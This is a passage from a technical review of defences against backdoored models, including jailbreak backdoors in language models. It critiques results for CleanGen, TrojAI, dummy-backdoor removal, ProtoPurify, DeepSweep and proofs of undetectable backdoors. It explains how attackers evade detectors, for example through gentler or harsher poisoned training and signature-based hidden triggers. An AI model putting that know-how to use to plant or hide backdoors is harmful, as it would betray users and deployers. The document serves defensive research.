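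CleanGen did best on both tasks. As the suspect model generates text, CleanGen compares the probabilities that this model and a second model give each token, and replaces tokens that the suspect model rates as far more probable. The defender therefore needs a second model that the same attacker has not compromised. This requirement is easy to overlook because BackdoorLLM's summary of the defences lists only whether each one needs data. CleanGen's 42% on jailbreaking is still well above the 26% of the original, unpoisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat.

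The temperature defence deserves more suspicion than its 18% on refusals suggests. Temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, the probability of choosing it at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A token that is 1,000 times as likely as another at temperature 1 is only 10 times as likely at temperature 3. With tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, unlikely ones then appear often, and the text stops making sense. Li and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 3 and used 3 for refusals and 0.5 for jailbreaking. Gibberish is unlikely to be counted as a refusal, so the low ASR may be due to ruined text.

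Their measure of damage would not show this. They used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text, and it was 7.66 both with and without the temperature defence. This is expected if they measured it on existing text, because the temperature used for writing does not affect that measurement. Pruning did cause measurable damage, raising perplexity to 11.93.

The defences were not tuned equally either. CleanGen and CROW ran with their designers' recommended settings, while Li and colleagues chose the best temperature for each task. This is oracle tuning if they chose it by ASR. The tuning could only have helped the temperature defence, so it cannot explain CleanGen's lead over it.

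### Gentler and harsher training

Detectors of backdoored language models can fail when the attacker merely trains the model differently. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024; published at EMNLP 2025) studied this with RoBERTa models trained to classify text. Classification is the easier case because a detector can try every possible target class.

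They tested three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger by using gradients to adjust embeddings. The third, the Meta Classifier, is a random forest that uses simple statistics of each layer's weights, such as the average and the maximum. They trained it on 80 clean and backdoored models and tuned it on another 20. On 140 models from a TrojAI round, PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models, and the other two caught 69% each. PICCOLO correctly cleared 96% of the clean models, DBS 83% and the Meta Classifier 100%.

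Yan and colleagues then made their own backdoored models for two tasks, judging film reviews and recognising hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. For each combination of task and trigger, they varied how intensively they trained the model on the poisoned data.

| | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 0.5% | 3% | 3% |
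| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Training stops | when the ASR reaches 70% | when the ASR reaches 70% | after 200 epochs |
| Final ASR | 74–91% | 75–98% | 75–100% |
| Clean accuracy | 92–95% | 92–95% | 91–95% |
| Harder to detect than moderate | in 12 of 18 cases | – | in 12 of 18 cases |

The 18 cases are the combinations of two tasks, three triggers and three detectors. The largest fall was on hate speech, where the Meta Classifier went from catching 100% of backdoored models to catching none. Even the count of 12 may understate the problem, because PICCOLO caught almost none of the moderately trained film-review models, so its results there could hardly get worse.

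An attacker loses little by training conservatively. On hate speech, conservative training lowered the word trigger's ASR from 91% to 79% and left clean accuracy at 95%. The settings are also fairly ordinary. TrojAI used learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00004 and poisoning rates from 1% to 10%, and the conservative attacker's rates are just below these ranges. The aggressive attacker's learning rate is just above TrojAI's, though 200 epochs is a lot of training.

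The two changes defeat detectors in different ways. After conservative training, the search can still move towards the trigger, but the trigger it finds is too weak to look like a backdoor. Aggressive training makes the model respond to the exact trigger and hardly at all to similar embeddings, so the gradients can't guide the search. It also changes the weights so much that they no longer resemble those of the models the Meta Classifier learned from. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at different intensities to the classifier's training set. A benchmark could include them too, since an attack family trained at only one intensity covers a small part of what an attacker can do.

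Their main experiment reports only the share of backdoored models caught. It does not show how a different threshold would have changed the balance between missed backdoors and false alarms, so a detector that caught almost none may still have ranked the models usefully.

### TrojAI's language models

By the time TrojAI reached large language models, its test sets had become very small.

| Round | Aim | Public training models | Hidden test models |
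|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models, April 2024 | detection | 12 | 12 |
| Instruction-following models, October 2024 | detection | 11 | 136 |
| Instruction-following models, October 2024 | removal | 2 | 21 |

None of these rounds had a separate holdout set. With a dozen training models or fewer, instead of the 1,000 or so in the early image rounds, a detector has to depend more on general signs of a backdoor.

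In the April round, the best entries of four teams had a perfect AUC of 1.0, but the test was small and the testers had made the triggers easy to find. If half of the 12 test models had backdoors, the AUC depends on only 36 pairs of a backdoored and a clean model, and one pair in the wrong order would lower it by almost 0.03. Each trigger was a fixed phrase with a fixed response, and a model would complete the phrase if given the beginning. Given "mercury", for example, a model continued with "laboratory thermometer", because that phrase had appeared so often in its fine-tuning data.

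Reese and colleagues also report testing those four entries on 12 models that the round had excluded because their triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Some detectors did much worse on these models, and the worst result was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, the same kind of test lowered the typical entry's AUC by less than 0.05, although most of the excluded models had much weaker backdoors. Weak backdoors are therefore not always harder to detect, but a detector that scores perfectly on strong backdoors may still miss weak ones.

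The testers later made the responses less predictable by training models to answer the user's question correctly and then advertise an invented product related to the question. The models wrote advertisements that were not in their training data. But the trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, so these rounds did not test triggers such as a topic or the course of a conversation.

The programme's final report nevertheless calls large language models an unsolved security problem and says that such subtle triggers make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The removal results support the first claim, since even the winning entry in the October round left an average ASR above 50%. The claim about detection goes beyond the evidence from the rounds, in which detectors did well against fixed phrases and were never tested on the subtler triggers. It is better read as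 a forecast, and Reese and colleagues describe their own work on sophisticated language-model backdoors as introductory.

### Two defences from 2026

Iwahana and colleagues remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model to give harmful replies when a known "dummy" trigger is present, then fine-tunes it again to refuse those same requests. Removing the dummy backdoor should also weaken the attacker's backdoor if both work through the same internal changes.

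To check this, they measured how a trigger $t$ changes the activations $h_\ell$ in layer $\ell$, averaged over a set $D$ of prompts:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big(h_\ell(x\text{ with }t)-h_\ell(x)\big).$$

Iwahana and colleagues compared the directions of these changes for pairs of jailbreak backdoors. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types, such as a word and a literary style. They acknowledge that the similarity may partly reflect the similar replies that jailbreaks produce.

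The experiments used "BadMagic" as the dummy trigger and tested the method against three others. The next table gives the attack success rates (ASRs), in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the defender starts from a finished model.

| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84 | 92.93 | 77.78 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58 | 87.88 | 24.24 |
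| Pruning | 74.75 | 91.92 | 70.71 |
| Quantization | 82.83 | 87.88 | 68.69 |
| CROW | 75.76 | 90.91 | 76.77 |
| BEEAR | 8.08 | 58.59 | 16.16 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.01 | 7.07 | 2.02 |

BEEAR, which looks for harmful directions in the model's internal representations and trains the model to resist them, comes close on the random string. But it cut the model's usefulness score on MT-Bench, a set of questions on which GPT-4o marks the model's answers out of 10, from 5.30 to 1.59, while the dummy backdoor left the score at 5.44. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the dummy backdoor lowered the score by about half a point, although Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial loss.

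Fine-tuning on refusals is the most informative comparison for the dummy backdoor, because both methods teach the model to refuse harmful requests. The dummy backdoor did much better against all three triggers, so ordinary safety training alone does not explain its success. The comparison with CROW and quantization favours the dummy backdoor, though, because it relies on the defender knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. A dummy backdoor that made a model insult its users did not reliably remove a jailbreak.

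ProtoPurify, the method that Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, propose, is meant for a company that cleans models for many customers and does not know the attacker's aim. The company trains pairs of models from the same base model, one on clean data and one on poisoned data, and subtracts their weights:

$$v=\theta_{\text{backdoored}}-\theta_{\text{clean}}.$$

ProtoPurify combines many such differences into "prototypes" and picks the one most similar to the suspect model's change from its base model. This similarity is fairly steady in the early layers and rises sharply in later ones. Starting at the layer where it rises, ProtoPurify shrinks the parts of the weight changes that point in the prototype's direction. Chen and colleagues report that this cut ASRs from nearly 100% to below 10%, and to 1.6% in some cases, with a loss of less than 3% in clean performance.

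| | Dummy backdoor | ProtoPurify |
|---|---|---|
| The defender holds | the model's weights; harmful requests with both harmful replies and refusals | the model's weights and those of its base model; pairs of simulated clean and backdoored models |
| The defender must know | the attacker's aim | neither the trigger nor the aim |
| Attacks | three types of trigger, mainly for jailbreaking | six attacks with one trigger, several triggers or no fixed trigger phrase |
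| Baselines and their settings | fine-tuning on refusals; pruning, fixed at 50%; quantization, fixed at 4 bits; CROW; BEEAR | six earlier defences |
| Adaptive attacks | not tested | tested |

The reported ASRs, 7% for one method and "below 10%" for the other, don't show which is better, because the papers use different attacks and measure lost performance differently. Chen and colleagues also include classification tasks, where a successful attack produces a wrong label instead of a missing refusal. ProtoPurify has a setting for how strongly it shrinks the suspect weights, and shrinking them more lowers the ASR but damages the model more. A ranking would therefore depend on where the tester set it and whether the baselines offered a similar trade-off.

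Even the baselines that both papers share are less useful for comparison than they look, because the papers implement them differently. Fine-tuning in BackdoorLLM means training on 100 ordinary instructions, while Iwahana and colleagues train on refusals. Pruning in BackdoorLLM removes half of the model's weights, while Iwahana and colleagues remove half of the parameters in a small add-on that contains the fine-tuning changes. CROW is a better basis for comparison. It failed against jailbreaks in both papers, on different models and mostly different triggers, so its failure is one of the more dependable findings about these defences.

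A direct comparison of the two newer methods could start from BackdoorLLM's code, which Iwahana and colleagues already used for their experiments. It would have to treat the attacks that ProtoPurify simulates as development attacks and keep other attack families for the final test. The tester would also have to decide whether to tell the defender the attacker's aim. If the defender isn't told, the dummy-backdoor method would need several dummies for different aims. Iwahana and colleagues suggest this extension, but expect it to require more computation and perhaps make the model somewhat less useful.

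## Whether one policy can be recommended against all attacks

A policy is one or more defences and a rule for choosing their settings, which the defender fixes before knowing the attack. A company that cleans models for many customers, the kind of user ProtoPurify is designed for, would like a single policy that works against every attack. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explicitly searched for one in *DEEPSWEEP*, using image classifiers.

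### How DeepSweep searches for a policy

In DeepSweep, the defender first distorts some clean images and fine-tunes the suspect model on them, which should weaken the backdoor and prepare the model for distorted images. Once the model is in use, the defender distorts every incoming image, which should spoil the trigger.

To decide which distortions to use, Qiu and colleagues collected 71 image transformations, such as flips, blurs, compression and added noise. They also prepared eight backdoored models, three for the search and five for validation. The search goes as follows:

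1. Apply each transformation on its own, and keep it only if clean accuracy (CA) stays above 70% on all three search models.
2. Of those that remain, take the six that leave the lowest average ASR.
3. Apply all six to 10,000 clean images and fine-tune each backdoored model on the results for five epochs.
4. Try every combination of the six on incoming images, and choose the one with the lowest ASR, provided it beats using all six by at least one percentage point.

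The six were three median filters (which replace each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours), a lens-like distortion, random shrinking with padding, and a random mixture of shifting, rotating and rescaling. The random mixture worked best on its own but still left an average ASR of 58.3%. For incoming images, the search chose this mixture and two of the median filters.

The policy's two stages, fine-tuning the model and transforming incoming images, work much better together. Against one search attack, which adds a faint perturbation to the whole image, applying all six transformations without fine-tuning left the attack success rate (ASR) at 42% and cut clean accuracy (CA) to 61%. Fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 39% and a CA of 78.5%, while the full policy left an ASR of 18% and a CA of 81%. Fine-tuning alone removed a watermark trigger from a face-recognition model, but a coloured-square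 trigger on the same faces still had an ASR of 100%.

The evidence for using three transformations on incoming images instead of six is weak. The average ASR on the search attacks was 9.0% with three and 9.8% with six. This difference comes from five images out of 200 in a single attack and is just under the one point the algorithm requires. Some of the transformations are random, so another run might have chosen a different combination.

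### DeepSweep against Neural Cleanse

Qiu and colleagues report an average ASR of 5.3% for DeepSweep over the eight attacks, compared with 38.9% for Neural Cleanse, the best of the older defences they tested. The table gives the percentages used to calculate these averages.

| Trigger | Dataset | Used for | ASR, no defence | DeepSweep, ASR / CA | Neural Cleanse, ASR / CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
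| Faint perturbation | CIFAR-10 | search | 98.5 | 18.0 / 81.0 | no result |
| Altered pixels in a corner | CIFAR-10 | search | 99.0 | 8.0 / 82.5 | no result |
| Watermark | faces | search | 100 | 1.0 / 91.0 | 2.5 / 88.0 |
| Watermark | CIFAR-10 | validation | 100 | 4.5 / 78.5 | 8.5 / 89.5 |
| Coloured square | CIFAR-10 | validation | 100 | 4.0 / 78.0 | 15.5 / 91.0 |
| Coloured square | faces | validation | 100 | 1.5 / 87.0 | 1.0 / 81.0 |
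| White square, one target | traffic signs | validation | 98.5 | 3.5 / 90.5 | 19.0 / 96.0 |
| White square, each class to the next | CIFAR-10 | validation | 67.0 | 2.0 / 76.5 | no result |

Neural Cleanse could not identify a target class for three of the attacks, so it had nothing to repair. Qiu and colleagues write that they filled these gaps by assuming that the defender knows the class. But the average comes to exactly 38.9% if we fill them with the attack success rate without any defence. Filling them this way is fair for a user who doesn't know the attack.

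On the five attacks that both could handle, DeepSweep's average ASR is 2.9% and Neural Cleanse's is 9.3%, a much smaller gap. Their average CAs are 85.0% and 89.1%, compared with 91.7% for the undefended models. Someone who could accept losing at most five points of CA on average would therefore have to choose Neural Cleanse for these attacks.

Two of DeepSweep's results are doubtful. For the attack that sends each class to the next, the table above repeats the figures in Qiu and colleagues' comparison, but these belong to a different policy, which applies all six transformations to incoming images. Another of their tables gives the chosen policy an ASR of 3.0% and a CA of 67.0%. The undefended model had a CA of 87.5%, so the loss is about 20 points instead of 11. The same table gives an ASR of 18.0% for the watermark on CIFAR-10, where the comparison gives 4.5%. The 18.0% is probably a copying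 mistake, because its whole row duplicates the row for the faint perturbation. If it were correct, DeepSweep's average ASR over the five shared attacks would be 5.6%, still lower than Neural Cleanse's.

Each rate was also measured on only 200 images. An ASR of 3.5% is seven images, and chance could easily move it by two or three points. Chance could move a CA of 85% by about five points.

DeepSweep also needs a lot of clean data. The face dataset has 11,070 training images, so a defender with the 10,000 clean images given to DeepSweep could almost train a new model. Qiu and colleagues fairly gave the same number to the other defences that fine-tune, but they fine-tuned for only one epoch after pruning and for five epochs in DeepSweep. They also chose DeepSweep's settings, and no other defence's, using its results on three of the eight attacks.

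The validation attacks are a weak test of generality because they resemble the search attacks. The watermark appears in both groups, and the squares are in the bottom right corner, like the altered pixels in the search attacks. With DeepSweep, the average ASR was about 3% on the validation attacks and 9% on the search attacks, so the validation attacks were apparently easier to defend against. None of the eight attacks warps the image or leaves the labels correct.

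Qiu and colleagues claim only that DeepSweep should work against new attacks within the categories it has searched. They exclude from this claim triggers with a meaning of their own, such as a pair of glasses or a green car. They think an attacker could get around the policy, but that its random transformations would make this difficult. They did not test such an attacker. An obvious attempt would be to apply the same transformations to the poisoned images during training, so that the model learns to recognise the distorted trigger.

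### Triggers that look like ordinary features

The excluded triggers lead to a more general problem. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that nobody can separate triggers from ordinary features of the data without assuming something about one or the other. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. A network trained on these pictures tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats. Each altered picture is a fairly plausible picture of a cat in a hat, so a detector that flagged it would have to flag other unusual but harmless pictures too.

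An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier classify the picture as a tennis ball. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on clean data contain natural counterparts of most of the backdoors that attackers inject.

These examples show that an attacker can try to violate a defence's assumption, though they don't rule out defences that make one. Khaddaj and colleagues make the same point about certified defences, which guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change a prediction. These defences assume that every feature a model needs appears in more examples than the attacker can poison. Real datasets contain many useful but rare features, so an accurate model can be guaranteed only against small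 attacks.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that is harder to violate, namely that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when $k$ of its training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k),$$

the effect of adding one more such example. A successful backdoor has to be strong at some point, because the trigger does nothing when $k=0$ and works well once all the poisoned examples are present. If some natural feature were stronger, it would itself make a better trigger.

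To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 for each attack. They then deleted the most suspicious tenth of the training images and trained a new network. The assumption failed in one of the eight tests because a random half of the training set already contained so many poisoned images that adding more had no effect. The estimated strengths separated poisoned from clean images with an AUC of only 60.9% in that test. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUC to 99.3%. They also deleted a fifth of the images in this test because more were poisoned. They diagnosed the problem by looking at the poisoned images, which a real defender could not identify. The eight results don't come from one fixed policy, since both settings were changed for this test.

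### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove a stronger result for the case where a customer pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. In one construction, the company adds a hidden check to a finished model that changes the answer if small details of the input contain a valid digital signature. In a loan application, for example, the signature could be in the last digits of the amount requested. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, and without the key nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.

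This construction works for any classifier, but it hides the backdoor only from defenders who query the model, because someone who reads the network's weights might notice the check. A different construction hides the backdoor even from a defender who has the weights and the training data. In this one, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and random networks with one hidden layer, but not deep networks trained in the usual way. Like much of cryptography, it assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard for any efficient algorithm.

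The result still rules out a reliable detector for everyone who buys models from strangers. It leaves three other approaches open, each with a condition:

- The company could prove that it ran the training algorithm correctly, using random numbers that the customer supplied or could check. This works if the customer is only renting computers, but not if the company also designs the training.
- The customer could fine-tune the model. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature backdoors survive this, and leave open whether the better-hidden ones can.
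- The customer could add random noise to each input. This works if the customer knows how much the attacker alters inputs, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use larger alterations.

An attacker who only poisons data is weaker because the victim runs the training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences like Spectral Signatures would probably expose such an attacker. That seems optimistic, given how badly Spectral Signatures did against the hidden-trigger attack. But the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues gives no reason to think detecting poisoned data is impossible.

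### Checking one input at a time

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input activates one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from the distribution.
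3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier $f^*$ from the same class. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, with equal probability, and has to say which.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, the original and backdoored classifiers could simply swap roles, and no defender could distinguish them. With a random trigger, the best possible probability of winning is

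$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\Big).$$

Here $\Theta$ hides a constant factor, and $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. A higher VC dimension gives the attacker more freedom to change one answer without changing the others.

The winning defence learns a new classifier from a small sample of inputs that the suspect model has labelled. Since the backdoor changes few answers, a small sample will usually contain none of the changed ones. To check an input, the defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most of the new classifiers disagree with the suspect model's label for it. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that changes at most one answer in a million, the defender provably has at least about a 98.5% chance of winning.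 A network with millions of parameters can have a VC dimension in the millions, and the proof then doesn't guarantee that the defender will do better than guessing.

The general version of this defence can also take an impractically long time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast version exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They also prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. The attacker scrambles the circuit so that nobody can find the altered answer inside it. Even the original circuit in this proof is scrambled and gives random-looking answers, unlike an ordinary image classifier. The proof rules out a fast defence that works for the whole class, but it does not show that ordinary trained networks are indefensible.

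Some defences are much faster than learning a new model. In a decision tree with 1,000 leaves, a leaf 30 questions deep receives about one in a billion uniformly random inputs. Together, all leaves at least that deep receive fewer than one in a million. A backdoor that changes very few answers has to involve a deep leaf, so the defender can follow the input down the tree and reject it if it goes too deep, which takes no longer than making a prediction.

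### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Washing your hands removes germs whether or not you can see them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison to explain how a defender might remove an undetectable backdoor. Their method comes from an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo $n$, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

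$$C(x,+,y)=P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big).$$

The $u$ cancels out, so the answer is right if all three calls are right, which happens about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly correct. The user doesn't need to know where $P$ goes wrong.

A similar method works for a model that predicts a number, provided the true values are close to a linear function of the inputs. The defender picks two random points on a straight line with the suspicious input and uses the model's predictions at those points to estimate the value at the input. Each point is random on its own, so it rarely lands where the attacker has changed the answer. Taking the median over many repetitions removes the occasional bad result. The procedure needs no labelled data.

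But extending the line magnifies errors. With 100 input features, a suspect model that predicts prices would have to be accurate to within 50 cents on most inputs to guarantee an answer within $1,000. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce the magnification somewhat when the noise in the true values is harmless, and they give another version for polynomials. For yes-or-no inputs, they can rebuild a whole clean model if the true labels depend on a few strong patterns, as in a shallow decision tree.

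The guarantee requires no trust in the model. The defender has to check that the model is accurate on average, which takes a small labelled sample, and assume that the true labels have a simple mathematical form. The theorems also require a known distribution of inputs, which is uniform in the main cases. Nobody has shown that photographs or conversations satisfy these conditions, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence for practical use preliminary.

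Adding noise to an input is a weaker defence than drawing points from the whole distribution, because noise samples only nearby points and an attacker can change the model's answers at all of them. Drawing from the whole distribution also handles triggers chosen by the attacker, whereas Christiano and colleagues have to assume the trigger is chosen at random.

### Choosing by access and by attack family

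None of these results supports a single policy for everyone. A more modest option is to use different defences in different situations. Defenders know what they have access to before any attack, so they can set a rule based on access in advance. They usually can't do this with a rule based on the attack family, because they don't know which family the attack belongs to.

Khaddaj and colleagues' tests show how much knowing the attack's family could help. They compared their method with Spectral Signatures and with Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL), which assumes that training on poisoned examples does not make a model better at classifying clean ones. The table gives percentage accuracy on images with the trigger, so higher is better.

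| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defence | Spectral Signatures | ISPL | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label A | 1.5% | 19.9 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Dirty-label A | 5% | 12.9 | 13.6 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| Dirty-label B | 1.5% | 49.6 | 78.2 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| Dirty-label B | 5% | 10.7 | 13.3 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
| Clean-label, adversarial | 1.5% | 75.6 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
| Clean-label, adversarial | 5% | 41.9 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
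| Clean-label, plain | 5% | 71.7 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| Clean-label, plain | 10% | 52.1 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

Spectral Signatures worked well against the adversarial clean-label attacks but badly against three of the four dirty-label ones, so anyone using it would want to know the attack's family. ISPL, however, did slightly better even where Spectral Signatures did well. Khaddaj and colleagues' method was within 2.7 points of the best defence on every attack, so knowing the family would add little for anyone able to run it, though its settings were changed for one test.

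The families in the table are also too broad to support a reliable rule. In earlier tests, Spectral Signatures failed against a clean-label attack and succeeded against a dirty-label one, which is mostly the reverse of its results here.

Sometimes the defender's procedures rule out a family of attacks. If a company collects pictures from the public but has trusted staff label them, outside contributors can't carry out a dirty-label attack. The company can then choose a defence by its results on clean-label attacks alone.

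The next table lists suggested defences to test first in several situations. It is only a shortlist, because leading defences often failed when testers changed the dataset.

| What the defender has | Defences to test first | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect training set and control of training | ISPL; Meta-Sift for a large dataset | ISPL did worse on the plain clean-label attack; Meta-Sift lost most accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
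| Own data and training algorithm, rented computers | proof of correct training | cost, and who chose the random numbers |
| Finished image classifier and some clean images | ANP with a few hundred images, DeepSweep with thousands | ANP's settings; DeepSweep's loss of accuracy |
| Access to an image classifier's predictions only | SCALE-UP | blended triggers and dark pictures |
| Chatbot's weights and a good guess at the attacker's aim | dummy backdoor | tests mainly on jailbreaks |
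| Weights of a chatbot and its base model, aim unknown | ProtoPurify | whether its simulated attacks resemble the real one |

### Combining detectors

A defender who can't tell which method suits the attack could use several at once. Reese and colleagues tried this with the detectors that teams had submitted to the first nine numbered rounds of TrojAI. They took the best detectors in each round and trained a second model to combine their probabilities into one prediction. The second model was either LASSO, a weighted sum that can leave out unneeded detectors, or a support vector machine (SVM), which uses all of them. They trained these combinations on each round's hidden test models and evaluated them on its holdout models. The table gives the holdout cross-entropy, where lower is better.

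| Round | Task | Best single detector | LASSO | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | images | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2 | images | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3 | images | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4 | images | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5 | sentiment of reviews | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6 | sentiment of reviews | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7 | names in text | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| 8 | answering questions | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
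| 9 | several text tasks | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

A combination did best in all nine rounds on the models used to train it, but in only five on the holdout models. (Reese and colleagues write that both combinations also won on the holdout models in round 6, but their table contradicts this.) The comparison slightly favours the single detectors, because the table shows whichever one did best on the holdout models, but choosing the single detector by its test score also gives a count of five. Some of the failures were severe, with LASSO in round 2 and the SVM in round 8 doing worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.693.

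Majority voting is limited partly because the detectors make similar mistakes. If three detectors are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time when their errors are independent, but still only 70% when they always make the same errors. In TrojAI, the average correlation between two detectors' outputs was between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on the round. In most of the first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams' best detectors misjudged the same 4% to 14% of the clean models, and a majority vote would repeat those false alarms.

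Reese and colleagues did better with random forests in the two rounds where they tried them. A forest using every eligible detector scored 0.148 in round 3 and 0.203 in round 6, where the earlier combinations had lost to a single detector. Combining methods from different teams helped, since forests limited to one team's detectors scored worse, between 0.233 and 0.380 in round 3 and between 0.280 and 0.329 in round 6. Most of this benefit needed only a few detectors, since a forest using five of the 17 in round 3 scored 0.149.

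This is good evidence for combining different detectors when the defender has hundreds of labelled models like the suspect one. It is weaker evidence that the combination would work against unfamiliar attacks, because the holdout models came from the same round as the models used to train the combination.

### The cost of adding safeguards

TrojAI's final report recommends defence in depth, arguing that no single safeguard is enough. It advises organisations to vet their data sources, check where models come from, filter inputs, secure the systems that run the models, and watch for unusual behaviour. Filters and repairs often reduce a model's accuracy, but checking its origin does not.

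Suppose a defender runs five input filters, each of which rejects 5% of clean inputs and catches 60% of triggered ones. If their errors are independent and the defender rejects anything that any filter flags, the share of clean inputs rejected is

$$1-0.95^5\approx 22.6\%.$$

The defender can reduce this by requiring more than one filter to agree.

| Rule for rejecting an input | Clean inputs rejected | Triggered inputs caught |
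|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 5% | 60% |
| Any of five filters flags it | 22.6% | 99.0% |
| At least two of five flag it | 2.3% | 91.3% |
| At least three of five flag it | 0.1% | 68.3% |

Requiring two flags seems to be an excellent compromise only if the filters flag inputs independently. If all five flagged the same inputs, every rule in the table would reject 5% of clean inputs and catch 60% of triggered ones. Real filters can flag nearly the same inputs when they share an assumption. STRIP and SCALE-UP both flag inputs whose predictions stay the same when the picture changes, so a trigger that such changes break could escape both.

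Adding a second repair can undo the first. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, pruning alone left the white-square backdoor in the traffic-sign model with an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.0%, but fine-tuning the pruned model on clean images raised it to 54.5%. For the watermark on CIFAR-10, the same step raised the ASR from 19.5% to 65.0%. They think fine-tuning helped the model relearn the trigger. DeepSweep's two stages did work better together, so a defender has to test each combination.

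Combining defences that examine different parts of the system probably helps. An input filter and a repair that prunes neurons may cover each other's weaknesses, since in Tajalli and colleagues' measurements, attacks with fainter triggers left traces in the parameters at least as strong as those of other attacks. An attacker who knows about both defences could still try to evade them together, so an adaptive test should attack the whole combination, with the settings the defender will use.
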